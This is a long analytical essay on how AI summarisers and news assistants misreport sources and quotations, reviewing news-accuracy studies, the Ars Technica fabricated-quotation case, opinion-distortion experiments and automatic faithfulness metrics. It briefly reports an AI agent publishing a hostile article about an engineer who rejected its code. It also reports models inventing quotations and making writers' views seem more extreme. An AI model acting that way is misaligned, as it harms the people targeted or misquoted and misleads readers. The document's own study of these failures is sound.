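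Some of the most misleading answers got almost every detail right. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. Only the word "analysed" was wrong. The source had recorded 219 disasters but had enough information to investigate only 29, and found that climate change had intensified 25 of those. A reader of the answer would think that climate change had worsened about 11% of the disasters examined, when the share was 86%.

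Copilot's account of a Czech radio debate reported one side's view and omitted the other's.

### Signs of improvement, and tests since

The BBC had run a similar test on its own in December 2024, so it could compare results over six months. The share of answers with a significant fault fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. Failures to separate fact from opinion fell from 12% to 3%. Significant inaccuracies fell only from 31% to 25%, which could well be due to chance.

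The first round used paid versions of three of the assistants and the second used free ones, which should have made the second round harder. But the second round's organisers had to choose their questions further in advance, so fewer questions concerned developing stories, which assistants tend to handle badly. It is not known how far these differences offset each other.

The EBU doesn't appear to have repeated the study in 2026, and its October 2025 figures were still in use at an EBU event on AI governance that July. Newer tests have measured somewhat different things. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 factual questions based on same-day BBC reporting over two weeks in February. They used newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but were testing whether chatbots get recent facts right, which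 a chatbot can do without reporting anyone's opinion or words.

A study by the start-up Forum AI produced another figure that is easy to misreport. According to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions. Their answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time, but only about 36% contained a factual error. Reporting this as "Chatbots get elections wrong 90% of the time" would repeat the mistake in the 45% headline. Forum AI graded the answers with its own model, so the 36% figure also depends on that model's accuracy.

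### Quotations Scott Shambaugh never gave

In February 2026, an AI agent apparently published a hostile article about Scott Shambaugh, a software engineer who had rejected its code. The technology site Ars Technica covered the story on 13 February and attributed several quotations to Shambaugh and his blog. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* reports his response that the quotations "were not written by me, never existed" and looked like AI hallucinations.

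Ars Technica withdrew the article two days after publishing it. In its *Editor's Note* (2026), editor-in-chief Ken Fisher confirmed that an AI tool had generated the quotations and called this a serious failure of the site's standards. He wrote that staff had reviewed recent work and found no other instances, and that this appeared to be an isolated incident. Futurism's *Drawing Lines* reports that Ars Technica later dismissed the reporter.

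This case is unusually well documented because Shambaugh denied the quotations were his and the publisher confirmed that an AI tool had invented them. Shambaugh found the error himself, and he was best placed to do so because he knew what he had written. The article named his blog as a source, so anyone else could have searched it for the quoted sentences.

### Real words attached to the wrong story

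*One Sheet*, a newsletter from the media news site Mediaite, summarizes other newsletters about the media for subscribers who don't want to pay for them all. In April 2026, it reported that Brian Stelter, who covers the media for CNN, had framed a story about a sports reporter as a case study in the difference between "internet whispers and investigative reports". The words were Stelter's, but Semafor found that he was discussing coverage of the congressman Eric Swalwell. He had mentioned the sports reporter in the same edition without comparing the two stories.

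A search for the quoted phrase would have found it in Stelter's newsletter and seemed to confirm the report. Someone had to read the surrounding sentences to catch the error.

Semafor lists other misattributions. An earlier issue of *One Sheet* attributed Stelter's observation about a Fox News presenter to Dasha Burns of Politico, then attributed an observation from the *Washington Post* to Stelter. *One Sheet* also credited Nieman Lab, which covers journalism, with a statistic from Press Gazette, and twice attributed invented quotations to the newsletter Status. Status and Nieman Lab complained, and Mediaite published corrections to the Status items.

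When Semafor asked whether AI had caused the errors, the newsletter's author, Colby Hall, said he used AI only in a limited way, mainly "as a copy and organizational aid", and that the summaries and judgements were his own. By his account, the errors arose in data entry. He kept a spreadsheet of other newsletters with columns for the source, writer, topic, angle, summary and takeaway. He said one of the false Status quotations was his own misinterpretation, which he had entered in his notes as though Status had published it. Mediaite's editor-in-chief said Hall blamed sloppiness rather than AI, and suspended him pending an investigation.

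Hall's explanation is plausible, since a slip between spreadsheet rows could easily attribute one source's observations to the next. A model combining several items could make the same mistake, however, so the case isn't good evidence of what AI does, but it shows how a paraphrase can replace its source. Hall listed no column for the speaker's exact words, so nothing beside a wrong summary in the sheet would have revealed the error. A language model working from such notes could report them faithfully and still misquote Status.

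### Errors that nobody complains about

The Ars Technica case proves that a fabricated quotation can pass from an AI tool into a published article. Even a complete list of known cases wouldn't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many articles reporters have written with similar tools, or how many of those contained errors that went unnoticed.

The list also gives a poor idea of which faults are common. Suppose a thousand articles contain 10 invented quotations and 100 softened paraphrases. If five of the quotations but only one of the paraphrases are publicly reported, invented quotations will seem five times as common as softened paraphrases, when they are actually a tenth as common.

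Actual detection rates are unknown, but invented statements are probably caught more often than softened or omitted ones. A search of the source can often settle a complaint of "I never said that", but "I said it more angrily than that" is harder to prove and seems petty. If a summary turns the councillor's "sham" into "concerns", she might be relieved, and residents who would have wanted to know about her accusation won't know she made it. People whom a summary leaves out have no false quotation to point to, and may never learn that the summary exists.

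The EBU study supports this suspicion. Its journalists looked for faults whether or not anyone had complained, and they found significant problems with context in 376 answers and with direct quotations in 128. The comparison is rough, because missing context covers much more than partial reports of what someone said. But both published cases here came to light through false quotations or attributions rather than omissions.

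The journalists were also better placed than ordinary readers to check the answers, because they knew their own organisations' reporting and were rating answers as part of their work. Even so, some needed several hours to check a single answer. Shambaugh and Status also knew the original words and could object in public. When an AI tool writes up a private conversation, such as a care visit or a staff meeting, the people who spoke may never see the notes, and outsiders have no recording to compare them with. Misreports of these conversations could be common even if no cases are published.

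## Whether annotators, speakers and readers notice the error

Someone has to notice an error before anyone can complain about it or correct it. Annotators might notice it because researchers ask them to compare summaries with their sources. Speakers might notice it because they know what they meant, and readers might too, at least if they remember the event or have reason to be suspicious.

### Questions that guidelines leave open

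Researchers often have two annotators label the same summaries and then calculate Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. A kappa of 0 means the annotators agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 means they agree perfectly. Without this correction, agreement can look high simply because most of the material is sound. Two annotators who each pass 90% of sentences at random will agree on 82% of them on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

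Careful annotators may still disagree if their instructions leave a question open. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied one such question in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, namely how much outside knowledge a summary may draw on. In one example, an article says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and a model's summary says that he has won the Masters Tournament six times. An annotator who knows that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket will probably mark the summary's claim as supported, while one who doesn't may mark it as invented.

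Ding and colleagues added two labels for such cases. A sentence is "Out-Dependent" if it doesn't follow from the source alone but does follow from the source together with outside knowledge. It is "Ambiguous" if it or the source has two readings that would receive different labels. In one summary, a factory was relocated "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The source supports this if 2007 is the date of the protests, but not if it is the date of the move. Two graduate students applied the labels to 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries.

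| Label | Share of sentences |
|---|---|
| Explicitly supported by the source | 61% |
| Implied by the source | 13% |
| Out-Dependent | 9% |
| Ambiguous | under 1% |
| Fabricated | 12% |
| Contradicts the source | about 3% |

With only two labels, annotators must mark Out-Dependent sentences as either faithful or unfaithful. If they mark them faithful, about 15% of all sentences are unfaithful, and if they mark them unfaithful, about 24% are. The choice matters more for GPT-5, because 6% of its sentences are clearly unfaithful and another 16% are Out-Dependent or Ambiguous.

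Annotators can also supply outside knowledge without realising it. Ding and colleagues took their articles from an earlier dataset, whose annotators had all accepted a summary that dated a Booker Prize shortlist to 2014. They report that the article said only that this was the prize's 46th year. They are less convincing about another sentence, which the earlier annotators had all marked as an error. The source reported Turkey's claim that a Russian jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", and the summary changed this to Syrian airspace. Ding and colleagues relabelled the sentence as Ambiguous because "its" could refer to either country. But Turkey almost certainly meant its own airspace, so the earlier annotators seem to have been right.

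One annotation rule makes the labels less useful for reported speech. The annotators treated a quotation as reliable if its source was clear, and allowed a summary to state its contents as fact. Under this rule, "The budget goes to a vote tonight after a sham consultation" would pass, although it no longer attributes "sham" to the councillor. A summariser can therefore score perfectly on such labels and still drop every attribution, so anyone who uses human labels as a standard also needs to read the annotators' instructions.

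### One label for a whole summary

Many datasets give each summary a single label, under the rule that one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether annotators follow this rule or accept summaries that are mostly right.

The datasets had no labels for individual sentences, so Zhang and colleagues had five open-weight models score each sentence as 1 (faithful) or 0 (unfaithful). They then combined each summary's scores by taking either the minimum, which follows the strict rule, or the mean, which gives partial credit. A summary with one unfaithful sentence out of three gets a minimum of 0 and a mean of 0.67. If annotators follow the strict rule and the models judge sentences well, the minimum should correlate better with the annotators' labels.

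The mean correlated better than the minimum for all five models on two of the four datasets, and for three of the five on the other two. Most of the differences were small. With Qwen3 32B, the most accurate model, the correlations on the dataset AggreFact-Other were 0.24 for the mean and 0.19 for the minimum. The clearest result came from HaluEval, a dataset of 20,000 summaries, but its labels may not come from human annotators. Zhang and colleagues describe them as human, whereas Ding and colleagues list ChatGPT as the annotator.

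Mistakes by the models could produce the same pattern, because a single false alarm lowers the minimum to 0 but lowers the mean only slightly. Zhang and colleagues compared the models' labels with a person's for 492 sentences and calculated that the models' error rates were too low to explain the result.

All five models flagged at least one sentence in 40% of the summaries that annotators had labelled faithful in AggreFact-Other, but in only 2% of those in AggreFact-CNN. A person rechecked 51 of the disputed sentences from the three datasets other than HaluEval and found 37 unfaithful. This is more persuasive than the correlations, though the sample is small.

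The original annotators may have missed these errors, or seen them and still thought the summaries good enough. The study can't show which. Asking for a label on each sentence would help in either case, but annotators could still miss an error within a sentence. For example, an annotator might accept "She supports the budget and called the consultation a sham" because half of it is right. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared people's labels for sentences with models' judgements of the smaller claims inside them.

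A "faithful" label for a whole summary is therefore weak evidence that every part of it is faithful. Tuning an automatic scorer to match such labels may make the scorer too lenient.

### When a model points out the error first

If annotators miss errors, a model could show them where to look. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check news summaries from two older datasets. Each model gave a reason for its verdict and quoted any words it considered unsupported. Two of the researchers then rejudged 141 of the cases in which the two models and the original label didn't all agree. They could see the original label and both models' reasons.

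When the two models both disagreed with the original label, the adjudicators sided with the models in 70 of 84 cases. They did so in 43 of the 44 cases where the models had found an error in a summary that the original annotators had passed, but only 27 of the 40 where the models had passed a summary that the annotators had faulted.

Atasoy and colleagues suggest that models can catch subtle errors that people overlook. This is plausible, particularly because Zhang and colleagues also found errors in summaries that annotators had passed. But the adjudicators always saw the models' claim of an error before they decided. Someone who reads that a phrase is unsupported, along with a sensible-sounding reason, may object to wording they would otherwise have accepted. Giving the same summaries to other people without the models' reasons would show how large this effect is.

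Other parts of the procedure also favoured the models. The adjudicators used their own definitions of hallucination. If they still disagreed after discussing a case, they settled it by a majority vote that included each model's verdict. Nobody rechecked the summaries on which the models and the original label had agreed, so full agreement could only rise.

The adjudicators agreed on 88% of the cases from one dataset and 83% of those from the other. But they judged most of these summaries unfaithful (83% and 73% respectively), so they would often have agreed by chance. If each adjudicator used that label at those rates, kappa was about 0.57 for both datasets, which is only moderate for two colleagues looking at the same evidence. Labels made this way are useful for finding errors in a dataset but poor for grading the models that proposed them.

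### Writers who approve a stronger version of their views

A speaker knows what she meant, so she seems the best person to check a paraphrase of her opinion. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people do this. Over several studies, 2,939 British writers gave their opinions on political questions with and without a model's help, and 11,091 readers judged the results.

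In the main study, 1,501 writers each responded to three propositions, such as one in favour of compulsory Covid-19 vaccination. For each one, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote a paragraph from the rating, the list or the writer's own paragraph. The researchers asked each writer to edit the model's paragraph until it reflected the writer's opinion.

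The writers edited 23% of the paragraphs, and most of their edits were minor. They preferred the model's version in 63% of cases, preferred their own in 16%, and had no preference in the rest. Convenience can't easily explain their preference for the model's version, because they had already written a paragraph themselves.

Readers rated both versions on 29 attributes of the text and its writer without knowing that AI was involved. The researchers left out the cases in which writers preferred their own paragraph, since those writers probably wouldn't have used the model's. On 100-point scales, the writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident in the model's version. They also seemed friendlier and less angry, and the model's paragraphs seemed 23.4 points more informative.

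When the researchers asked writers how acceptable it would be for AI to make these changes, the average rating was 81 out of 100 for making their writing clearer and 35 for making their political opinions seem more extreme.

Some of the changes were unavoidable, because a model given only a rating has to make up the reasons for it. Across the 20 attributes with 100-point scales, the average change was 10.5 points when the model had only the rating, and 4.8 points when it had the writer's full paragraph and instructions to rewrite it, the task closest to paraphrasing.

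### Whether the writers were right to approve

When writers preferred the model's paragraph, 52% of the time they said it reflected their opinion better than their own did. This is a serious objection to calling the changes distortions. Many people struggle to put their views into words, and a hesitant paragraph can hide a firm opinion. If the model's version makes such a writer sound more confident, readers may understand her better.

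Röttger and colleagues could check this because they had also asked writers about themselves, including how confident they were. Readers' impressions matched the writers' answers less well when a model had helped. This counts against the objection overall, though it doesn't show that any particular writer was wrong. The model may have included a reason that a writer held but forgot to mention, while also making her sound surer than she was. Some writers may have come to agree with an argument after reading it.

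The objection is weaker when the text reports something already said. The councillor might read "She raised concerns about the consultation" and decide that it expresses her view better than "sham" did. She may be right, but a resident reading the minutes wants to know what she told the council. Speakers can still catch mistakes in a paraphrase if they are asked whether it matches what they said.

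### Failed warnings and a costly remedy

A lack of warning may not explain why the writers accepted the changes. In a second study, with 669 writers, Röttger and colleagues showed some of them a pop-up before they edited the model's paragraph and again before they chose between the versions. None of the pop-ups reliably affected how often writers edited the paragraph or preferred it, including one that warned that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme.

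Röttger and colleagues think this suggests that measures aimed at users can't stop unwelcome distortions from spreading, but that goes beyond what they tested. Each version of the pop-up went to fewer than 200 writers, so the study could have missed a small effect. The pop-ups also described a general tendency without identifying any sentence as too strong, so a writer could believe the warning and still see nothing wrong with her own paragraph. A tool that highlighted each claim stronger than her own might work better.

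In a third study, with 769 writers, the researchers tried to change what the models wrote. They first added a 113-word instruction that described the problem and told the model not to distort the writer's stance. With the instruction, the models' paragraphs seemed 6.2 points more extreme than the writers' own, compared with 7.4 points without it. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

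Reranking, in which a model produces several candidate paragraphs and a program picks one, worked better. Röttger and colleagues trained one model to predict how extreme readers would find each candidate, and another to predict, from the writer's list of reasons, how extreme they would find her own paragraph. The program chose the candidate whose predicted extremeness was closest to that of the writer's paragraph, penalizing candidates more for seeming too extreme than for seeming too moderate. This reduced the average distortion from 7.4 points to 3.4.

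Reranking also made the paragraphs less popular with writers, who preferred the model's version in 48.8% of cases with reranking and 58.9% without it. Readers who thought a writer extreme also tended to think her clear and confident, and reranking reduced all three impressions. A company that judges its writing assistant by how many suggestions users accept would therefore have a reason to keep the distortion.

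The writers had little at stake, and someone sending a letter to her employer might edit more carefully. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may distort opinions differently. But the writers were better placed to spot a misreport than most speakers are, because they had just set out their own views, could compare both versions, and had instructions to correct anything that didn't fit.

### What readers trust and remember

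Good prose can win the trust of readers who never see the original. Röttger and colleagues gave a new group of readers 20 pence for each paragraph they read. Readers could keep the money or send some to the paragraph's author, who would supposedly receive triple the amount sent and decide how much to return. Readers sent 1.56 pence more to authors who had used AI. In a separate test, AI-assisted paragraphs also shifted readers' opinions by 1.41 points more on a 100-point scale.

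Both advantages were larger for the paragraphs that the model had distorted most (2.49 pence and 2.87 points). Distortion may not have caused the extra trust, because the models tended to change weak writing most, so their most distorted paragraphs were probably compared with weaker human ones. Still, readers' trust did not protect them from the distortion.

An inaccurate summary can mislead even people who witnessed the original event. Sim, Eiger and Kohno tested this in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (2026), an experiment described by Techno-Science. Participants watched an animation in which a car reached a junction with either a stop sign or a yield sign, turned, and hit a pedestrian. One or two days later, they read a ChatGPT summary that named either the correct sign or the other one. The researchers then asked them to answer from their memory of the video. Among the 328 people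 in the analysis, 83.6% of those who read an accurate summary identified the sign correctly, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one.

If the question offered only the two signs, people who read the misleading summary did slightly worse than they would have by guessing. The 39-point gap may overstate the harm, because the accurate summary could have reminded people of a sign they had forgotten. A group whose summary didn't mention the sign would show how much each kind of summary contributed. Some participants may also have paid no attention to the sign and relied on the text.

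The researchers told some participants that an AI had written the summary and others that a human transcriber had. The AI label didn't significantly reduce the effect of the false detail. The MIT Media Lab describes related experiments in which chatbots that inserted misinformation into a conversation caused more false memories than misleading text did.

Sim, Eiger and Kohno's experiment used a video as the source, and memory for a road sign may differ from memory for what someone said. A person may well remember the councillor's "sham" because it was striking, but forget the condition attached to her vote. Still, the result gives a reason to doubt that people who attended a meeting will correct its minutes from memory. If they read the minutes first, they may remember the meeting as the minutes describe it.

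### Shoppers who read a summary of a review

A misleading summary can also affect readers' decisions. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment in which 70 people read either original product reviews or models' summaries of them. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. Participants were also willing to pay 4.5% more for products with the more positive summaries, according to ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy*.

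*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, the published paper, gives the main result as "32% more likely". The increase from 52% to 84% is 32 percentage points, or about 62% in relative terms.

The experiment can't show how much summaries influence shoppers in general, because the researchers deliberately chose examples with extreme changes, such as a negative review that became positive. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, an earlier version of the same paper, reported how often such changes occurred. They had four models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics, and GPT-4o mini classified each review and summary as positive, neutral or negative. Adding up the changes in each direction gives these shares:

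| Model | Summary more favourable than the review | Summary less favourable | Changed from negative to positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.9% | 8.1% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.5% | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.6% | 7.3% | 2.1% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 10.7% | 23.8% | 2.2% |

None of these models made reviews appreciably more positive overall, and Phi-3 often made them less positive. The most common change was from positive to neutral. The published version covers more models, so its mix of changes may be different, but a shopper would rarely have seen the kind of summary used in the buying experiment.

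ScienceBlog nevertheless reports that the models "lean positive". Its example of a softened review is a summary that presents a tablet's faults as minor drawbacks. This appears to be the same summary that Alessa and colleagues used to illustrate a change from neutral to negative. Their summary ends with the reviewer returning the tablet.

The buying experiment doesn't test whether shoppers notice errors, since nobody asked them to look for any.

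### How much an approval is worth

The value of a reviewer's approval depends on how often she approves faulty summaries. Suppose that 20 of 100 summaries contain a serious error, and that she approves 95% of the sound ones and 70% of the faulty ones. She then approves 76 sound summaries and 14 faulty ones, so 16% of the summaries she approves contain a serious error, only slightly below the original 20%. If she approved only 20% of the faulty ones, the share would fall to 5%.

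Nobody has measured these rates for speakers checking summaries of their own remarks. The writers usually left the model's paragraph alone, which suggests that speakers would approve many faulty summaries. An objection is more informative than an approval, because a speaker who says "I never said that" has at least compared the text with her memory, whereas one who approves may just like how it reads. Approval from a reader who hasn't seen the source is evidence that a summary is clear or useful, but hardly any evidence that it is faithful.

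Human approval of a summary is most reliable when the reviewer has the source open, judges one claim at a time and follows written rules about attribution and outside knowledge. Even then, her verdict is an independent check only if she gives it before seeing a model's. People who rely on her verdicts can estimate how many errors she misses by planting known errors in the summaries she reviews.

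## Automatic measures of faithfulness

Checking summaries by hand is slow, and an auditor may have thousands of them, so researchers have looked for measures that a computer can calculate. Early measures compare the wording of two texts. Newer ones have a language model check the summary against its source, often one claim at a time.

### Shared words and similar words

Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, proposed scoring a machine's summary by the words and phrases it shares with a reference summary, which a person has written as the standard. One version, ROUGE-2, counts pairs of neighbouring words:

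ROUGE-2 recall = word pairs in the reference that also occur in the summary ÷ word pairs in the reference

Suppose the reference summary of the councillor's position is "She will vote for the budget only because the clinic money is in it." It has 13 word pairs.

| Summary | Shared pairs | ROUGE-2 recall |
|---|---|---|
| She will vote against the budget only because the clinic money is in it. | 11 | 0.85 |
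| She will vote for the budget. | 5 | 0.38 |
| Her support depends on funding for the clinic. | 2 | 0.15 |

The summary that reverses her vote scores highest, and the one that accurately rephrases her condition scores lowest. *FEQA* (2020) found the same weakness in real news summaries. Word-overlap scores correlated somewhat with human judgements of faithfulness when the summaries copied much of their wording from the article, but not when they rephrased it.

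BERTScore, from 2019, gives credit for synonyms. It computes an embedding for each token in its context, then looks for the most similar token in the other text:

precision = average, over the summary's tokens, of the highest similarity to any token in the comparison text

recall = average, over the comparison text's tokens, of the highest similarity to any token in the summary

The comparison text can be a reference summary or the source itself. High precision suggests that the summary adds little, and high recall suggests that it leaves little out. Researchers usually combine the two as F1 = 2PR / (P + R), which is low if either is low. Words used in similar settings tend to have similar embeddings even when they are opposites, so changing "for" to "against" may lower the score only slightly.

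### Entailment and question answering

An entailment model estimates how likely it is that one text follows from another. SummaC, from 2022, splits the source and the summary into sentences and has such a model score every pair. Its simpler version keeps the best match for each summary sentence and averages the results:

score = average, over summary sentences s, of the maximum, over source sentences d, of E(d, s)

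Here E(d, s) is the model's estimate that d entails s. The measure catches a plain reversal, which similarity scores can miss, but it can reject a faithful sentence whose support is spread over several sentences of the source. For example, "She would vote against a budget without the clinic money" follows from what the councillor said, but her sentence "Take that out and I'm against" doesn't mention a clinic or a budget. The average can also hide one serious error among many sound sentences.

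The other version of SummaC learns from examples how to combine the sentence scores, and it can fail badly on conversation. In *SAUCE*, Sung, Kandula and colleagues (2026) used a damaged model to produce strings of nonsense as summaries of Spanish phone calls. SummaC scored the nonsense 0.598 on average, compared with 0.641 for normal summaries of the same kind of call. Normal summaries of Arabic calls averaged only 0.221.

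Question-answering methods include QAGS, which Wang, Cho and Lewis published in 2020. A model writes questions about the summary, then answers each one twice, once from the summary and once from the source. The score is the average overlap between the two answers. If the summary says "She supports the budget", one question might be "What does she support?" The answer is "the budget" from both texts, so the summary gets the maximum score. The model writes no question about the clinic money, because it bases all its questions on the summary.

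*FEQA* used a similar method, and its scores correlated better with human judgements than word-overlap or entailment scores did. The entailment scores mostly showed no significant correlation, but that result is specific to the entailment models of 2020.

### Checking one claim at a time

FActScore, which Min and colleagues published in 2023, splits a text into short factual claims and reports the share that a trusted source supports:

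precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the summary

Running a large model on every claim is expensive. MiniCheck, from 2024, is a smaller model built to check claims against a source. It divides a long source into chunks, tests the claim against each, and keeps the highest score.

Claim checking is now common in evaluations of summaries. *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026) describes a competition whose organisers split each clinical note into claims, had Gemma 4 31B verify them, and scored faithfulness and coverage separately. One system had a hallucination rate of only 0.08% of claims, though this figure excludes any errors Gemma missed.

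The councillor's remarks show why the organisers were right to score coverage as well. A checker could reasonably pass both claims in the summary "She supports the budget. She raised concerns about the consultation", giving it a precision of 2/2. She did say she would vote for the budget, and someone who calls a consultation a sham presumably has concerns about it.

Coverage tests the opposite direction, starting from a list of the source's points:

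coverage = listed points that the summary entails ÷ all listed points

| The councillor's point | Does the summary entail it? |
|---|---|
| She will vote for the budget tonight. | Yes, more or less |
| Her vote depends on the clinic money. | No |
| She would oppose the budget without it. | No |
| The consultation was a sham. | No, "concerns" is weaker |

Strict coverage is 1/4. A more lenient checker that tests only whether the summary mentions each point's topic would accept "concerns" and report 2/4.

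Any check that looks only at what a summary includes, such as precision, will miss the dropped condition. Precision also misses the softened accusation, because a weaker claim is easier to support than a stronger one. A summariser optimised only for precision could therefore score well by being vague.

Coverage is a better test, but a coverage score doesn't show what kind of information is missing. One summary might read "She will vote for the budget tonight, and she called the consultation a sham", and another "She will vote for the budget tonight, but only because the clinic money is in it." Each entails two of her four points and contains no unsupported claims, but only the first makes her support sound unconditional.

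Splitting a text into claims can also lose a condition. If a model turns her first sentence into "she will vote for the budget" and "the budget contains clinic money", both claims are true, but neither contains "only because". An auditor can prevent this by keeping each condition in the same claim as the statement it limits. "She supports the budget" would then fail to cover the first point on the list.

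### Comparing a debate speaker by speaker

A claim checker can catch a misattributed opinion if it keeps the speaker's name in each claim. Similarity scores are less likely to catch it, because a summary that swaps two speakers still contains nearly all the right words. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* illustrates this with an invented debate about office spending. John supports spending more on doughnuts, Paul calls the proposal a waste of money, and Ringo wants pastries instead.

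| Summary | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore, whole debate | BERTScore, speaker by speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's opinions swapped | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Legitimate paraphrase | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

On both standard scores, the legitimate paraphrase comes last. The last column shows the study's remedy. A language model reads only the summary of the debate and writes down what it reports about one speaker: the issues, positions, arguments and proposals. A program then compares this reconstruction with the speaker's original speech, and averages the results over all the speeches:

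fidelity = average, over speeches, of BERTScore(speech, reconstruction)

If the summary swaps John's and Paul's opinions, the reconstruction of Paul's speech contains John's opinion and matches the original poorly. If the summary leaves Ringo out, there is nothing to reconstruct his speech from, and he scores 0.

With the remedy, the paraphrase scores higher than the two bad summaries, but only by 0.05 and 0.06. It still scores 0.21 lower than the faithful summary, so rewording lowers the score far more than it should. The method is better for comparing groups of speakers than for judging any one summary, because a model has presumably reworded the groups' speeches to about the same degree.

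To validate the reconstruction step, three annotators checked what the model had extracted for 30 speakers and judged it correct 96% of the time. Scores from four different models on 147 speeches correlated at 0.74 or higher. The researchers did not have people check whether a lower score meant that a summary misrepresented a speaker.

They applied the method to 50 debates from the European Parliament in 2005 and 2006, with 1,242 speeches. Five models wrote 2,000 summaries. Speaking order had the largest effect on how well a summary represented a speaker. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured early speakers, while Gemma 3 and Phi-4 favoured the last ones and left out many in the middle altogether. GPT-5 showed the least bias. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention made no significant difference to this bias. It did help to have a model summarise each speech separately,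 then combine the speeches' positions, arguments and proposals by type before writing the final summary.

Some extra space for early speakers is defensible, since the Parliament usually opens a debate with the member presenting the report and the main speakers for the party groups, but this doesn't justify leaving out the middle of the debate.

Speakers of languages other than English also scored lower in the Claude models' summaries, even when the models worked from the Parliament's official English translations. The measure itself may be a cause, because the program compared English reconstructions with speeches in their original languages, and a French speech may match an English text less closely than an English speech would. The researchers suggest that the translations lost information, and they acknowledge that their multilingual embeddings have limits in the less common languages.

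Left-of-centre parties scored better in the Claude models' summaries, and in Phi-4's after the change of method reduced its bias towards late speakers. BERTScore recall was higher for these parties, meaning that the summaries included more of what their members said. But the researchers found little sign that the summaries misrepresented other parties' members more often when they did mention them. The analysis controlled for speaking order but not for speech length or subject, so it can't establish that the models were biased towards left-of-centre opinions.

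### A list of facts that someone can check

SAUCE, the method that Sung and colleagues developed for phone conversations, measures precision and coverage in the same run. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4o extracts the facts from the summary.
2. An entailment model tests each fact against the conversation, five lines at a time. A fact passes if the model's score for any five lines exceeds 0.9. The share that passes is the faithfulness score.
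3. GPT-4o lists the 20 most important facts in the conversation. It does this five times, and the researchers join the lists, so a fact that it picks repeatedly counts for more.
4. The entailment model tests each of these facts against each line of the summary. The share that passes is the coverage score.

The method also lists which facts passed and which failed, so an auditor who doubts a score can check the failed facts against the conversation.

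Sung and colleagues tested SAUCE on summaries that GPT-4o wrote from two versions of the same calls, one transcribed and translated by people and the other by software. The software's many errors nearly halved average coverage, but the faithfulness score mostly stayed above 0.9, so an auditor who looked only at faithfulness would hardly have noticed the problem. For one call, GPT-4o wrote from the human version that a relative called Ernesto had bought a car and was learning to drive, but from the software version that he was planning to buy one. Coverage for that call fell from 0.6 to 0.2, and faithfulness only from 0.94 to 0.84. The researchers found that GPT-4o wrote more generic summaries when the transcript was poor.

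There is some reason to doubt the high faithfulness scores. To check the entailment model, the researchers ran it on conversations in which people had already labelled statements as supported or unsupported. It accepted 92.2% of the supported statements but correctly rejected only 39.7% of the unsupported ones. At these rates, a summary with 10% of its facts unsupported would score about 0.89 on average, and one with 30% unsupported would still score about 0.83. A stricter threshold of 0.98 raised correct rejections to 61.4%, but the researchers kept 0.9 because they thought recognising supported facts was more important. Some of the labels were doubtful, so the model's true error rate may be lower.

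Most of the statements that the model wrongly accepted had the wrong tense or the wrong speaker. One speaker said of an actor, "He plays on MURPHY BROWN," and the model accepted a statement that the speaker himself was on the show. In another case, it accepted a hypothetical as something that had happened. These mistakes are worrying for reported speech because the same model might accept a statement that presents a condition as a commitment or credits one councillor with another's opinion.

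The abstract reports strong agreement with human judgement. This claim rests on a small test in which 12 people ranked summaries by accuracy and informativeness, which gave 132 pairs to compare. Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair and 0 if they agree no more than by chance, was 0.475 between coverage and informativeness but only 0.259 between faithfulness and accuracy, barely above SummaC's 0.228. The participants agreed with one another on only 60% of the pairs, so no measure could have matched all of them closely.

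### Model judges and what they need to see

A language model can score a summary directly. G-Eval, from 2023, prompted GPT-4 to reason through a set of criteria before giving a score. Many evaluators now give the model a rubric, often a checklist of yes-or-no questions such as "Is every number in the summary also in the source?"

A judge that doesn't have the source can assess only whether a summary sounds right. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a user asked an assistant what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the assistant answered that the passages it had retrieved didn't include the cost. A judge shown only this answer found nothing wrong in any of three runs. When it also had the passages, it pointed out that the first one contained a price range.

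Researchers tested three judges on a large collection of labelled claims. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty claims that a judge flags and the share of sound claims that it passes. Guessing gives 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but the cheapest judge with the source did much better than the most expensive one without it.

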